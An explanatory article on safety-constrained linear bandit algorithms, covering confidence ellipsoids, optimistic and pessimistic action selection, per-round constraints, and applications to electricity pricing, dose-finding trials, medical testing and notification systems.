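# Safety-constrained bandits: why unknown constraints force cautious choices

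## Bandits, costs and limits that must hold every round

A safety-constrained bandit is a learning problem in which an algorithm chooses one action per round, sees only that action's noisy outcome, and must keep some cost below a limit while it learns which actions are good. The problem is hard because each action's cost depends on quantities the algorithm does not know.

One round of a drug trial begins when the twenty-first patient arrives. Doses range from 0 to 1, and the first twenty patients all received 0.2. Both the benefit and the toxicity of the drug rise with the dose, and the protocol limits the expected toxicity score to 0.3. Earlier studies established that a dose's expected toxicity never exceeds the dose itself, so 0.25 is certainly within the limit. The algorithm gives the patient 0.25 and records one noisy benefit score and one noisy toxicity score for that dose, but it gets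 no data on how the same patient would have responded to another dose, such as 0.6.

Without the toxicity limit, this is an ordinary bandit problem. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, describes such a problem as a game between a learner (here, the algorithm) and an environment. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment returns a reward for it. William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 because he was concerned about medical trials that kept assigning treatments blindly as evidence accumulated in favor of one. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush had people play a two-levered version of the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. Clinical trials remain the standard motivating example, although Lattimore and Szepesvári could not point to a trial that had used a bandit algorithm.

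Their textbook illustrates the dilemma with such a machine. After five pulls of each lever, the left one has paid 4 dollars on average and the right one 2, and ten pulls remain. Pulling left every time exploits the option that looks best so far. But the left lever paid out only twice in five pulls and the right lever once, which is little evidence. A few more pulls on the right would explore whether its lower average was just bad luck. In the drug trial, exploration may also harm the patient who receives a dose of uncertain toxicity.

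Researchers score a learner by its regret, which is the total expected reward it loses over all rounds compared with always playing the best action. When there is a safety limit, the comparison is with the best truly safe action. Suppose the drug's expected benefit equals the dose and its expected toxicity is half the dose. The best safe dose is then 0.6, where toxicity just reaches 0.3. Each of the first twenty patients added 0.4 to the regret, and the twenty-first added 0.35. Regret counts only expected rewards, so luck in individual outcomes does not affect it. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) ask at minimum that the average regret per round go to zero.

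### The linear model

Most of the theory assumes that expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the action. An action is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, for example the doses of $d$ drugs in a combination. In the notation of Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, the learner plays $x_t$ in round $t$ and observes

$$y_t = \theta\cdot x_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad z_t = a\cdot x_t + \eta_t .$$

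Here $y_t$ is the reward, $z_t$ is the cost, and $\epsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are noise. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The vectors $\theta$ and $a$ are fixed, and the learner doesn't know either of them. The learner knows the limit $b$, and an action $x$ is safe when $a\cdot x\le b$. If $x^*$ is the best safe action, the regret over $T$ rounds is $R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta\cdot(x^*-x_t)$.

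Linearity lets the learner use data from one action to predict another. If actions were unrelated, the learner would have to estimate each one separately, which is impossible for a continuous range of doses. Under the linear model, all the rewards depend on only $d$ unknown numbers, and all the costs on another $d$. Given one toxicity reading for a full dose of drug A and one for a full dose of drug B, the learner can predict the toxicity of half a dose of each together by averaging the two readings. In the one-drug trial, it can predict the toxicity at 0.6 by tripling what it measured at 0.2, though this also triples the measurement error. The learner can make such predictions only for linear combinations of actions it has tried, so it learns nothing about drug B from patients who take only drug A. The classical bandit with $d$ unrelated levers is the special case in which each action is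 a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

The noise has to be well behaved as well. The usual condition is that it is sub-Gaussian with scale $R$, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{s\epsilon_t}\mid \text{the past}\right]\le e^{s^2R^2/2}\quad\text{for every real number } s,$$

and likewise for $\eta_t$. In words, large errors are no more likely than this bound permits, and the bound is exact for a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The condition forces the noise to average zero and to have variance at most $R^2$. "The past" includes the choice of the current action, so the noise must average zero however the learner arrived at that choice. Any zero-mean noise confined to an interval of length $2R$ qualifies. A toxicity score that always lies between 0 and 1 therefore satisfies the condition with $R=1/2$, whatever its distribution.

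### Least squares and the confidence set

To estimate $a$ after $t$ rounds, the learner looks for the vector $v$ whose predictions $v\cdot x_s$ come closest to the observed costs $z_s$. Regularised least squares makes this precise by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty $\lambda\|v\|^2$ on the length of $v$. The solution is

$$\hat a_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t} z_s x_s, \qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sx_s^{\top}.$$

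The matrix $V_t$ records how much testing the learner has done and in which directions. The penalty $\lambda>0$ ensures that the estimate exists even before the actions have covered every direction, but it also pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. The same formula with $y_s$ in place of $z_s$ estimates $\theta$.

An estimate alone is of little use for safety. The learner also needs to know how wrong it could be, and for this the field relies mostly on the confidence set of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. It contains every vector $v$ with $\|v-\hat a_t\|_{V_t}\le\beta_t$, where the radius is

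$$\beta_t=R\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac{\det V_t}{\lambda^d}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $\|u\|_{V}=\sqrt{u^{\top}Vu}$ is a length that counts an error more heavily in directions where there are more data.
- $R$ is the scale of the noise.
- $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the user will tolerate.
- $\det V_t/\lambda^d$ compares the determinant of $V_t$ now with its value before any data, and grows as data come in.
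- $S$ is an upper bound on the length of the unknown parameter. The user has to supply it in advance, and the last term of the radius pays for the pull of the penalty.

If no action is longer than $L$, then $\log(\det V_t/\lambda^d)$ is at most $d\log(1+tL^2/(\lambda d))$, so the radius grows very slowly with the number of rounds. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) uses the radius in this form, with $L=\lambda=1$. Other papers, including Hutchinson and colleagues' paper, put the more compact $d\log((1+tL^2/\lambda)/\delta)$ under the square root, which follows from the determinant formula only when $d$ is at least 2.

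Geometrically the set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in directions the learner has tested often and wide elsewhere. As long as it contains the true $a$, the predicted cost of every action $x$ comes with an error bar:

$$|\hat a_t\cdot x-a\cdot x|\le\beta_t\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

In the one-drug trial, $V_t$ is a single number, $\lambda$ plus the sum of the squared doses, and the confidence set is an interval of half-width $\beta_t/\sqrt{V_t}$. With $R=0.1$, $S=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, twenty patients at dose 0.2 give $V_t=0.81$ and a half-width of about 0.47. If the estimate of $a$ is 0.5, the true value could still lie anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97. Reducing the half-width to 0.17 takes 180 patients at that dose. Twenty patients at 0.6 would give the same half-width, because their squared doses also add up to 7.2. The lower dose therefore gives less information per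 patient, but the algorithm cannot yet confirm that 0.6 is safe.

Standard regression intervals are not valid here because they assume that the experimenter fixed the inputs without looking at the results, whereas a bandit learner chooses each action using earlier noisy results. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, several earlier papers got this wrong. Their proof uses the running sum of noise times action, which is a martingale, meaning that its next step averages zero given the past. From this sum they build a nonnegative quantity whose mean never exceeds 1. By Markov's inequality, this quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and solving for the size of the sum gives the first term of the radius. They then apply the bound at the random round in which the confidence set would first fail, which shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameter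 stays in the confidence set in every round. A learner that estimates both $\theta$ and $a$ can allow a failure probability of $\delta/2$ for each, as Hutchinson and colleagues do.

The 2011 sets were also far smaller than their predecessors. In the paper's simulation setting (two dimensions, vectors of length at most 1, noise with standard deviation 0.1 and $\delta=0.0001$), the earlier bound of Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) gives a radius of about 25.5 at round 10,000, while the formula above, with $\lambda=1$, gives about 1.6. Later researchers have found tighter constructions in some cases, but the 2011 technique is still commonly used. For example, *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) derives its confidence ellipsoid from the same kind of martingale bound.

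### Optimism, the usual rule without limits

When there is no safety limit, the standard way to choose an action is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner considers every reward parameter in its confidence set and every available action, finds the pair with the highest predicted reward, and plays that action. This amounts to maximising

$$\hat\theta_{t-1}\cdot x+\beta_{t-1}\|x\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}},$$

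the estimated reward plus its error bar, and hence the rule's other name, the upper confidence bound or UCB. An action can score highly because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it. If the high score was deserved, the learner loses little by playing the action. If it was not, the result shrinks the error bar that caused the mistake.

The regret bound follows from the same idea. Suppose the confidence set contains the true $\theta$. The optimistic prediction for the chosen action $x_t$ is then at least as high as the true reward of the best action, because the learner also considered that action with the true parameter. The reward lost in the round is therefore at most the gap between the predicted and true rewards of $x_t$, which is at most $2\beta_{t-1}\|x_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. These gaps cannot stay large for long, because every play of $x_t$ adds to $V_t$ in that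 direction. Summing over rounds, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues obtain a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, when expected rewards lie between −1 and 1. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound grows only about tenfold, so the average loss per round goes to zero. The argument requires that the learner can choose the best action in every round, which an unknown safety limit can prevent.

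### When the learner does not know the costs

A limit doesn't cause this problem if the costs are known. If the trial's doctors had known that toxicity is half the dose, they would have excluded every dose above 0.6 before treating the first patient and run the optimistic rule on the rest. The regret bound would still apply, because the theorem holds for almost any bounded set of actions.

When costs are unknown, the learner must also learn which actions are safe. The true safe set consists of all actions $x$ with $a\cdot x\le b$, so the learner cannot determine it without knowing $a$, even if it knows $b$ exactly. After the twenty patients at 0.2, the confidence interval for $a$ runs from 0.03 to 0.97, so the highest safe dose could be as low as 0.31 or as high as the full dose of 1. An algorithm that was optimistic about toxicity would assume the most favourable value, 0.03, and give the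 next patient a dose of 1, whose real expected toxicity of 0.5 is far over the limit. The learner should instead be pessimistic about costs and play only actions that are within the limit for every parameter in the confidence set.

Papers differ in how the learner finds out about costs. In the work of Hutchinson and colleagues, and in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), the learner sees a noisy cost after each action. In the earlier model of *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019), it gets no cost reading. The limit depends, through a matrix the learner knows, on the same unknown parameter that determines the losses it is trying to minimise, so every observed loss also gives evidence about safety.

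All of them impose a per-round constraint. Written out, it is

$$\Pr\left(a\cdot x_t\le b\ \text{ for all } t=1,\dots,T\right)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Because "for all" is inside the probability, this requirement is much stronger than requiring safety with probability $1-\delta$ in each round separately. Over 1,000 rounds with $\delta=0.05$, the per-round requirement would allow 50 breaches on average, while the joint requirement allows at most a 5% chance of any breach. This is why it matters that the confidence set holds in every round simultaneously.

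The expected cost $a\cdot x_t$ of the chosen action has to stay below $b$, so a single patient may still have a toxicity score above 0.3 on a dose that satisfies the constraint. The limit applies to each round separately, so low costs in earlier rounds don't make a dangerous action permissible later. Pacchiano and colleagues contrast this with rules that cap total spending or compare cumulative reward with a baseline, under which the permitted actions depend on the history. Because the constraint applies from round one, before there are any data, the learner has to start with at least one action known to be safe, as the trial did with its dose of 0.2.

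## Systems whose safety limits depend on unknown quantities

A limit that must hold in every round makes most sense where a single breach does irreversible damage. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, reserve the term "safety constraint" for these cases. Breaking a safety constraint can wreck the equipment or kill someone, whereas a choice that breaks a feasibility constraint, such as a design requirement, is useless but harmless. They also give each problem a budget of permitted failures, which is often zero. This budget would vary widely across the applications that motivate research on safety-constrained bandits.

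The table describes four such systems. The electricity column comes from *Constrained Thompson Sampling for Real-Time Electricity Pricing with Grid Reliability Constraints* (Tucker, Moradipari and Alizadeh, 2019). The dosing column comes from *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), and the testing column comes from *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025). The last column combines two examples from the introduction to the paper by Pacchiano and colleagues.

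| | Electricity pricing | Drug dosing | Medical testing | Recommendations and notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The day's schedule of prices | A dose for this patient | Test this patient, or predict the result | An item to show, or a way of sending notifications |
| Reward | Total demand close to the day's target | Benefit of the drug | Tests saved | Clicks or engagement |
| Cost | Voltage and power flow at the grid connection | Toxicity | Share of wrong labels so far | Lost watch time, fewer return visits, opt-outs |
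| Limit | Voltage range and line capacity | Toxicity threshold | Maximum error rate | Maximum loss of users |
| Unknown parameter | How customers react to prices | How a patient's features affect benefit and toxicity | How a patient's features affect the risk of disease | How an action's features affect engagement and annoyance |
| Feedback | Total demand over the day | Noisy benefit and toxicity after the dose | The true result, only if the patient has a test | Noisy reward and cost after each action |
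| One violation | An overloaded line or transformer, or poor service | Harm to a patient, possibly permanent | An error rate above the maximum | Users who leave |
| Known safe action | None assumed; the existing tariff is a natural candidate | Zero dose | Test everyone | The company's current strategy |

### From an electricity price to a line load

Wind and solar farms produce power when the weather allows, which is often not when people want it. An aggregator, a company that coordinates the demand of many customers, can shift some of that demand by changing the price from hour to hour. It has no direct control over the load on the grid, though. In the model of Tucker and colleagues, a price reaches a power line in four steps:

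1. The aggregator announces the day's prices.
2. In each home, an energy management system picks the cheapest schedule that still does the job. An electric car that needs a certain amount of energy by morning charges in the cheapest hours before then.
3. Some customers also change what they ask for. On a hot day with high prices, one household turns off its air conditioning and its neighbour leaves it on.
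4. The loads of all the appliances add up, and the total determines the voltage and the power flow.

The aggregator can work out the cheapest schedule for each type of appliance, and it can derive voltage and flow from the total load. It cannot work out how many customers will change their habits. In symbols, the total load at prices $p$ is

$$D(p)=\sum_c n_c(p)\,D_c(p),$$

where $c$ runs over the types of appliance, $D_c(p)$ is the cheapest schedule for type $c$, and $n_c(p)$ is the number of appliances following it. These numbers vary from day to day, with a distribution that depends on the prices and on an unknown parameter $\theta$, the customers' sensitivity to price.

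Suppose a line can carry 5,000 kW and the neighbourhood already draws 2,000 kW at 2 p.m. The aggregator makes 2 p.m. the cheapest hour, and every car that responds charges at 7 kW. The line can take 428 such cars. If the aggregator knows only that between 300 and 600 cars will respond, the load could be anything from 4,100 to 6,200 kW. The line's capacity is fixed and known, but the aggregator sets prices, and it can't tell which prices are safe without knowing how its customers will respond. Automation adds to the risk, because all appliances of one type are supposed to pick the same cheapest schedule, so a low price brings them onto the line together.

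Learning $\theta$ is slow because the aggregator sees only the total load, not how much each type of appliance contributes, and can post only 365 price schedules a year.

Even an aggregator that knew $\theta$ exactly could not predict each day's load, so Tucker and colleagues require each limit to hold with probability at least $1-\mu$. This constraint is stricter than the previous section's because it applies to the actual load, not just the expected load, but looser because it permits a breach with probability $\mu$ on each day separately. With $\mu=0.05$, a given limit at a given hour could fail on about 18 days a year. Tucker and colleagues would then rely on protective devices such as relays, which can disconnect overloaded equipment. In their view, no learning algorithm can entirely avoid such events when conditions are random and the system's parameters are unknown.

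Their algorithm uses Thompson sampling instead of the optimistic rule. Each day it draws a value of $\theta$ at random from its current probability distribution and chooses the price that would be best if that value were correct. That price may overload the line under the real $\theta$, so a second version averages the probability of a breach over all values of $\theta$, weighted by their current probabilities, and keeps the average below a small number $\nu$. If the real $\theta$ has weight $w$, its breach probability is at most $\nu/w$. If $w$ never falls below 1%, the aggregator must hold the average to 0.05% to guarantee a real breach probability of at most 5%, and it will reject some safe prices as a result. The proof assumes that the real $\theta$ is one of finitely many candidates and has positive weight from the start. In effect, the initial distribution replaces a known safe action,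 and it would not protect a utility if it were badly wrong.

Amani and colleagues also motivate their work with power grids, but their model is much simpler. They make the cost linear in the action and describe the formulation as "certainly an abstraction" of the complications in such systems, though a natural first step. A newer pricing model shows how much it leaves out. In *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response*, Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026) assume that each household minimises its bill subject to fixed needs, such as a temperature range or a deadline for charging the car. Doubling every price then leaves each household's load unchanged, because the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest, whereas a load that was linear in the prices would double.

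Shang and colleagues learn day-specific prices from weather forecasts and observed demand, using a neural network whose output always lies in a permitted set of prices. That set is known in advance, so there is no unknown safety limit in the sense of the previous section. They minimise the peak load on the grid but don't guarantee that it stays under a line's capacity while the neural network is learning.

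They tested the method on simulated grids, including case studies of San Francisco, Atlanta and Phoenix. Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, treat customers' responses as random quantities whose distribution depends on the price, much as Tucker and colleagues do. They argue that uncertainty about these responses makes it impractical to set prices from a model alone, and they correct prices using feedback. Power grids give a convincing reason to study unknown limits, but both groups' evidence comes from simulations, so these papers don't show that an algorithm can respect those limits on a working network.

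Limits on voltage and line flow should apply at every moment, because low load on a line at night does not offset an overload the next afternoon. Transformers are a partial exception, because heat damage depends on how long an overload lasts as well as on its size.

### Why the best dose is often close to the limit

Cytotoxic cancer drugs kill cells. A higher dose kills more tumour cells and also more healthy ones, so benefit and toxicity rise together. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, point out that researchers who assume this can find the best dose by measuring toxicity alone. The best dose is then the maximum tolerated dose, the highest one with acceptable toxicity.

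The model of Dragazis and Pacchiano makes the argument precise. Write $s$ for the dose, between 0 and 1, and $X$ for the patient's features, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The expected benefit and toxicity are

$$g(s)\,r(X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(s)\,c(X),$$

where $g$ is a known curve that rises from 0 to 1, while $r$ and $c$ depend on unknown parameters. If the drug helps the patient at all, $r(X)$ is positive and more is always better, so the best dose is the highest one that the limit $b$ allows. Unless the patient can take the full dose, this means $g(s)=b/c(X)$, and the expected toxicity at the best dose is exactly $b$. The best dose of 0.6 in the previous section's trial sat on the limit for the same reason. A patient with impaired kidneys has a higher $c(X)$ and reaches the limit at a lower dose. (Dragazis and Pacchiano themselves impose a stricter limit, on the toxicity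 that actually occurs.)

A learner therefore cannot earn the full reward while staying far from the safety limit. It also cannot learn by always giving a dose of zero, the only dose that is safe whatever the parameters are, because a patient who gets no drug reveals nothing about its effects. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead assume known bounds on the parameters, the features and the noise, and use them to calculate a small positive dose that is safe for the first patient.

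Once a molecularly targeted drug has saturated its receptors, a higher dose may add toxicity without adding benefit. Aziz and colleagues note that toxicity can also be too low to guide the trial by itself. The best dose may then be well below the safety limit, and researchers have to measure efficacy too.

### A dose-finding trial in children with malaria

Chaponda, Gwasupika and colleagues (2026), in *Sevuparin in children with severe malaria*, report a trial with many of the features of a bandit problem. They wanted to find the maximum tolerated dose of sevuparin, a relative of the blood thinner heparin, for children in hospital with severe malaria. They planned to give each child three infusions, eight hours apart. They worried mainly that the drug would slow clotting too much, so they counted a dose-limiting toxicity whenever a standard measure of clotting time rose above 95 seconds,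 2.5 times the upper limit of normal. A child whose clotting time exceeded that limit got no further infusions.

The trial used the continual reassessment method. Researchers start with a guessed curve for the probability of toxicity at each dose, update it after every small group of patients, and let it recommend the next dose. Here an independent committee reviewed each recommendation. Earlier work in adults had found 1.5 and 3 mg/kg safe and had seen longer clotting times at 6 mg/kg, so the team had some grounds for starting at 1.5. The trial enrolled 23 children between September 2022 and March 2025. Three had no usable clotting measurements, which leaves 20 in the main analysis. In the order in which the team tried the doses, the results were:

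| Dose (mg/kg) | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Children with a toxicity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The team chose 3 mg/kg. None of the six children with a toxicity had bleeding. One child in the trial died, and the clinicians and an independent review judged the death unlikely to be related to the drug.

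At both 4 and 5 mg/kg, the two children treated while the dose was being raised had no toxicity, but the two treated while it was being lowered did. Two clean results are weak evidence, because a dose that is toxic to half of all children will still produce two in a row a quarter of the time. The four clean results at 3 mg/kg aren't conclusive either, since a dose that affected 30% of children would produce them 24% of the time. The trial has somewhat more evidence than this, because the fitted curve also uses the results at other doses. To show with 95% confidence that a dose affects fewer than 30% of children, using only data from that dose, researchers would need nine children in a row without a toxicity. Doing this for six dose levels would take 54 children, even if none of them had a toxicity.

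This is probably the main reason dose-finding trials don't work like the learner in the previous section. With only 20 patients, such a cautious learner might never get far from its starting dose. The continual reassessment method, in its usual form, picks the dose whose toxicity, by the best current estimate, is closest to a target. Aziz and colleagues define the maximum tolerated dose the same way, with a target usually between 0.2 and 0.35. Under this definition, the maximum tolerated dose can be more toxic than the target. If the target is 0.3, a dose that harms 33% of patients is preferred to one that harms 25%.

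### Other trials, and bandit algorithms for dosing

Some trials use a simpler rule, the 3 + 3 design. *Ibrutinib in Combination with Lenalidomide Revlimid/Dexamethasone in Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma (AFT-15)* describes it for a blood cancer trial. Three patients get a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. If two or more do, the trial returns to the next lower dose and adds patients there if only three have received it. If a dose causes dose-limiting toxicity in half of all patients, there is a one in eight chance that none of the first three has it and the trial moves to a higher dose.

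*A Phase 1 Trial of Fimepinostat in Children and Adolescents* reports that one of six patients had a dose-limiting toxicity at 45 mg/m², and the researchers recommended that dose for further study. The next three patients at that dose all had one, which triggered the trial's stopping rules, and the researchers cut the recommendation to 35 mg/m². Across all nine patients, the toxicity rate at the higher dose was 4 in 9. If that were the true rate, six patients would show one toxicity or none about 17% of the time. At the lower dose, one of five evaluable patients had a toxicity, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate ran from 0.5% to 72%. By the standards of the previous section, the researchers could not have called either dose safe.

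Bandit researchers have tried to improve on existing trial designs, so far only in simulation. Aziz and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling so that each patient's chance of getting a particular dose equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the maximum tolerated dose. The simplest version starts with no information about which doses are more toxic, so the first patient is as likely to get the highest dose as the lowest. More refined versions use the fact that toxicity rises with dose, and these typically did better than established designs in simulated trials.

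For the simple version, Aziz and colleagues prove that the expected number of patients given any particular wrong dose grows only with the logarithm of the size of the trial. Suppose the target rate of harm is 0.3, one dose hits it exactly, and another harms half of all patients. The leading term of the bound for the second dose is then about 11.5 times the natural logarithm of the number of patients. In a trial with 20 patients, that is 34, which is more than the number of patients, so the bound guarantees nothing. Aziz and colleagues present the result as one for large trials.

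In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) require every choice to respect a safety limit with high probability. They assume that the lowest dose is safe for every type of patient and that toxicity never falls as the dose rises. They mention earlier algorithms that met the limit by raising the dose one level at a time, but without theoretical guarantees. They tested their own method in a simulated trial, while Dragazis and Pacchiano used synthetic and real-world datasets. The real trials above used clinical designs that learn from patient to patient without a safety guarantee for each round.

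### Whether a dosing limit should apply per round

When each round treats a different patient, a per-round limit is the right form, because nobody can justify overdosing one patient by pointing to the low doses that others received. Losalka and Scarlett add that it may be impossible to change a dose after giving it, so a learner can't rely on correcting a mistake partway through. The limits in clinical protocols are also easy to write in this form. *Abemaciclib in combination with therapies for patients with metastatic breast cancer* defines the maximum tolerated dose as the highest one at which fewer than 33% of patients have a qualifying toxicity. If the cost is 1 for a patient with a qualifying toxicity and 0 for one without, the expected cost is the probability of such a toxicity, and the protocol's rule becomes a limit of 0.33 on expected cost.

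Harm can build up within one patient. Four of the six toxicities in the malaria trial appeared one hour after the second infusion, so a learner that treated a single infusion as the action and checked its effect an hour later would have missed most of them. Treating the whole course as one action would include these toxicities but delay feedback, and in cancer treatment the delay can be serious. The abemaciclib researchers counted toxicities from later treatment cycles as well as the first. A learner that waited for all of these before treating the next patient would learn very slowly, but one that didn't wait would choose doses before some toxicities had appeared.

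### Testing a patient or relying on a prediction

The COVID-19 pandemic motivated Baharav and colleagues' algorithm, SCOUT (Safe Contextual Online Understanding with Thresholds). Patients arrive at a hospital one at a time, with features such as temperature and blood oxygen. The hospital can either test a patient to learn whether they are sick or predict this from the features. SCOUT is designed to use few tests while keeping the share of wrong labels below a chosen rate $\alpha$.

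Under the model, a patient with features $x$ has the disease with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta\cdot x})$. The patient is probably sick when $\theta\cdot x$ is well above zero and probably healthy when it is well below zero, and the two are about equally likely when it is near zero. A hospital that knew $\theta$ would test everyone for whom $|\theta\cdot x|$ is at most some threshold and rely on predictions for the rest. The lowest acceptable threshold depends on $\theta$ and on the mix of patients, since a population with many borderline cases produces more errors at the same threshold. The hospital knows neither $\theta$ nor the mix of patients at the start.

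The safety requirement is

$$\Pr\left(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\text{label } t \text{ is wrong}\}\le\alpha\ \text{ for all } n\le T\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Like the per-round constraint, this constraint must hold after every patient, but it applies to a running average. With $\alpha=0.05$, a single mistake among the first 19 patients would break it, as would a tenth mistake before patient 200. Every correctly labelled patient adds a little to the allowance for later mistakes.

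In this problem, a limit on the running average is much less restrictive than a limit on each round. Baharav and colleagues scale the features and $\theta$ so that $|\theta\cdot x|$ never exceeds 1, so even the most confident possible prediction is wrong with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%. A limit of 10% on each patient's error probability would therefore force the hospital to test every patient. A limit on the running average allows some predictions because tested patients count as zero errors. With $\alpha=0.1$, the hospital can skip the test for at most about 37% of patients and still keep the expected overall error rate within 10%.

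Whether this is acceptable depends on whom the rule should protect. To limit the number of infected people who escape quarantine, an average over all patients is a sensible measure, although it treats a missed infection and a false alarm as equally bad. Baharav and colleagues suggest separate limits for the two as an extension. For a patient who goes home untested, the relevant number is 27% or more, even when the average is low.

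Feedback also works differently here than in the other applications. The hospital sees a patient's true condition only if it runs the test, so it never finds out which of its predictions were wrong and can't measure the error rate it has to control. SCOUT bounds this rate using the model, with safety margins for the uncertainty about $\theta$, the mix of patients and random variation. Early on, these margins leave no room for predictions, so the algorithm takes the action known to be safe, which is to test everyone. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin for random variation alone uses up the whole error allowance until about patient 970, going by the formula in the paper.

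As it learns, SCOUT approaches the policy of a hospital that knows $\theta$ and the mix of patients. Baharav and colleagues prove that the expected number of extra tests, compared with that policy, grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their simulations used only synthetic patients, with two or eight features and error limits of 5% or 10%. The error rate started far below the limit and rose slowly towards it without crossing it. The paper cites work on the design of Greece's COVID-19 testing system as an example of a real setting where such a limit makes sense, but does not test SCOUT there.

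### Recommendations and notifications

A video service can show an item that many people will click but that leads them to watch less afterwards or makes them less likely to come back. An app can send notifications that bring users back today but annoy some of them into opting out. Pacchiano and colleagues treat the immediate response in both examples as the reward and the loss of users as the cost. They use these examples to motivate their model, but their experiments are simulations.

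A company already has a strategy that earns a reasonable reward, and it knows roughly how many users that strategy loses. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore think it makes sense to assume that the reward and cost of this safe action are both known. A cautious learner can stay near the current strategy for a while without giving up much, whereas a drug trial starts from a zero dose, which gives the patient no benefit.

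The feedback fits the model less well. A click arrives within seconds, but a user who is tired of notifications may take weeks to leave, and by then the app has sent many more. A company would therefore have to wait to see whether users leave or use an early sign of annoyance instead.

A limit on each message can also allow large losses over time. Suppose each notification makes a user opt out with probability 0.5%, and the company has set a limit of 1% per notification. Every message is within the limit, but after 100 messages, 39% of users have gone. To lose at most 5% of users over those 100 messages, the company would have to cap the probability at about 0.05% per message. At that rate it would see about one opt-out in 2,000 messages, which makes the opt-out probability very hard to learn. A per-message limit is still useful against a single campaign that drives away many people at once,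 but for slow attrition, a limit on the total number of users lost would be closer to what the company cares about.

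## Why the learner cannot identify every safe action

A learner that plays only actions within the safety limit for every parameter in its confidence set will reject many safe actions. Better statistical methods can reduce how many it rejects, but no algorithm can eliminate the problem, because early on the learner would see much the same data whether those actions were safe or not.

### A separate safe set for each possible parameter

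For any possible cost parameter $v$, let $S(v)$ be the set of actions with $v\cdot x\le b$. The true safe set is $S(a)$. The learner doesn't know $a$, only that it lies in some set $C$ of candidates. Before the first round, $C$ contains whatever prior knowledge allows, and later it is the confidence set. The learner can guarantee only the actions that are safe for every candidate, which form the estimated safe set:

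$$E=\bigcap_{v\in C}S(v)=\{x:\ v\cdot x\le b\ \text{ for every } v\in C\}.$$

If an action $x$ is outside $E$, at least one candidate $v$ has $v\cdot x>b$, and the learner cannot rule out that $v$ is the real parameter.

With a single drug, the highest candidate slope has the smallest safe set, so it alone determines $E$. With two drugs, there may be no single worst candidate. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and the learner knows that a full dose of one drug has toxicity 2 and a full dose of the other has toxicity 0.5, but not which is which. It can then give at most a quarter dose of either drug alone, even though one of them is safe at full dose. The intersection of the candidates' safe sets can therefore be much smaller than any one of those sets.

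When $C$ is the ellipsoid from the first section, the highest cost of $x$ over all candidates is the estimated cost plus its error bar. The intersection then has an explicit form:

$$E_t=\{x:\ \hat a_t\cdot x+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le b\}.$$

Recent work still uses this construction. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), each agent in a network builds such a set from its own confidence region.

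### What the learner must know before the first round

The learner chooses its first action without any data, so the probability that it picks a particular action is the same whatever the real parameter is. Suppose it picks some $x$ outside $E$ with probability $p$. At least one candidate parameter puts $x$ over the limit, and if that candidate is the real parameter, the learner breaks the constraint with probability at least $p$. The per-round constraint allows a total failure probability of $\delta$ over all rounds, so $p$ can't exceed $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the learner could pick such an $x$ in one trial out of twenty, but this would use up the entire allowed failure probability and leave none for statistical errors in later rounds.

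This argument depends on requiring safety for every candidate, which Tucker and colleagues' pricing algorithm does not do.

If $E$ contains no available action, the learner cannot guarantee that its first action is safe. It therefore needs prior knowledge, usually a bound on the unknown parameter or a known safe action.

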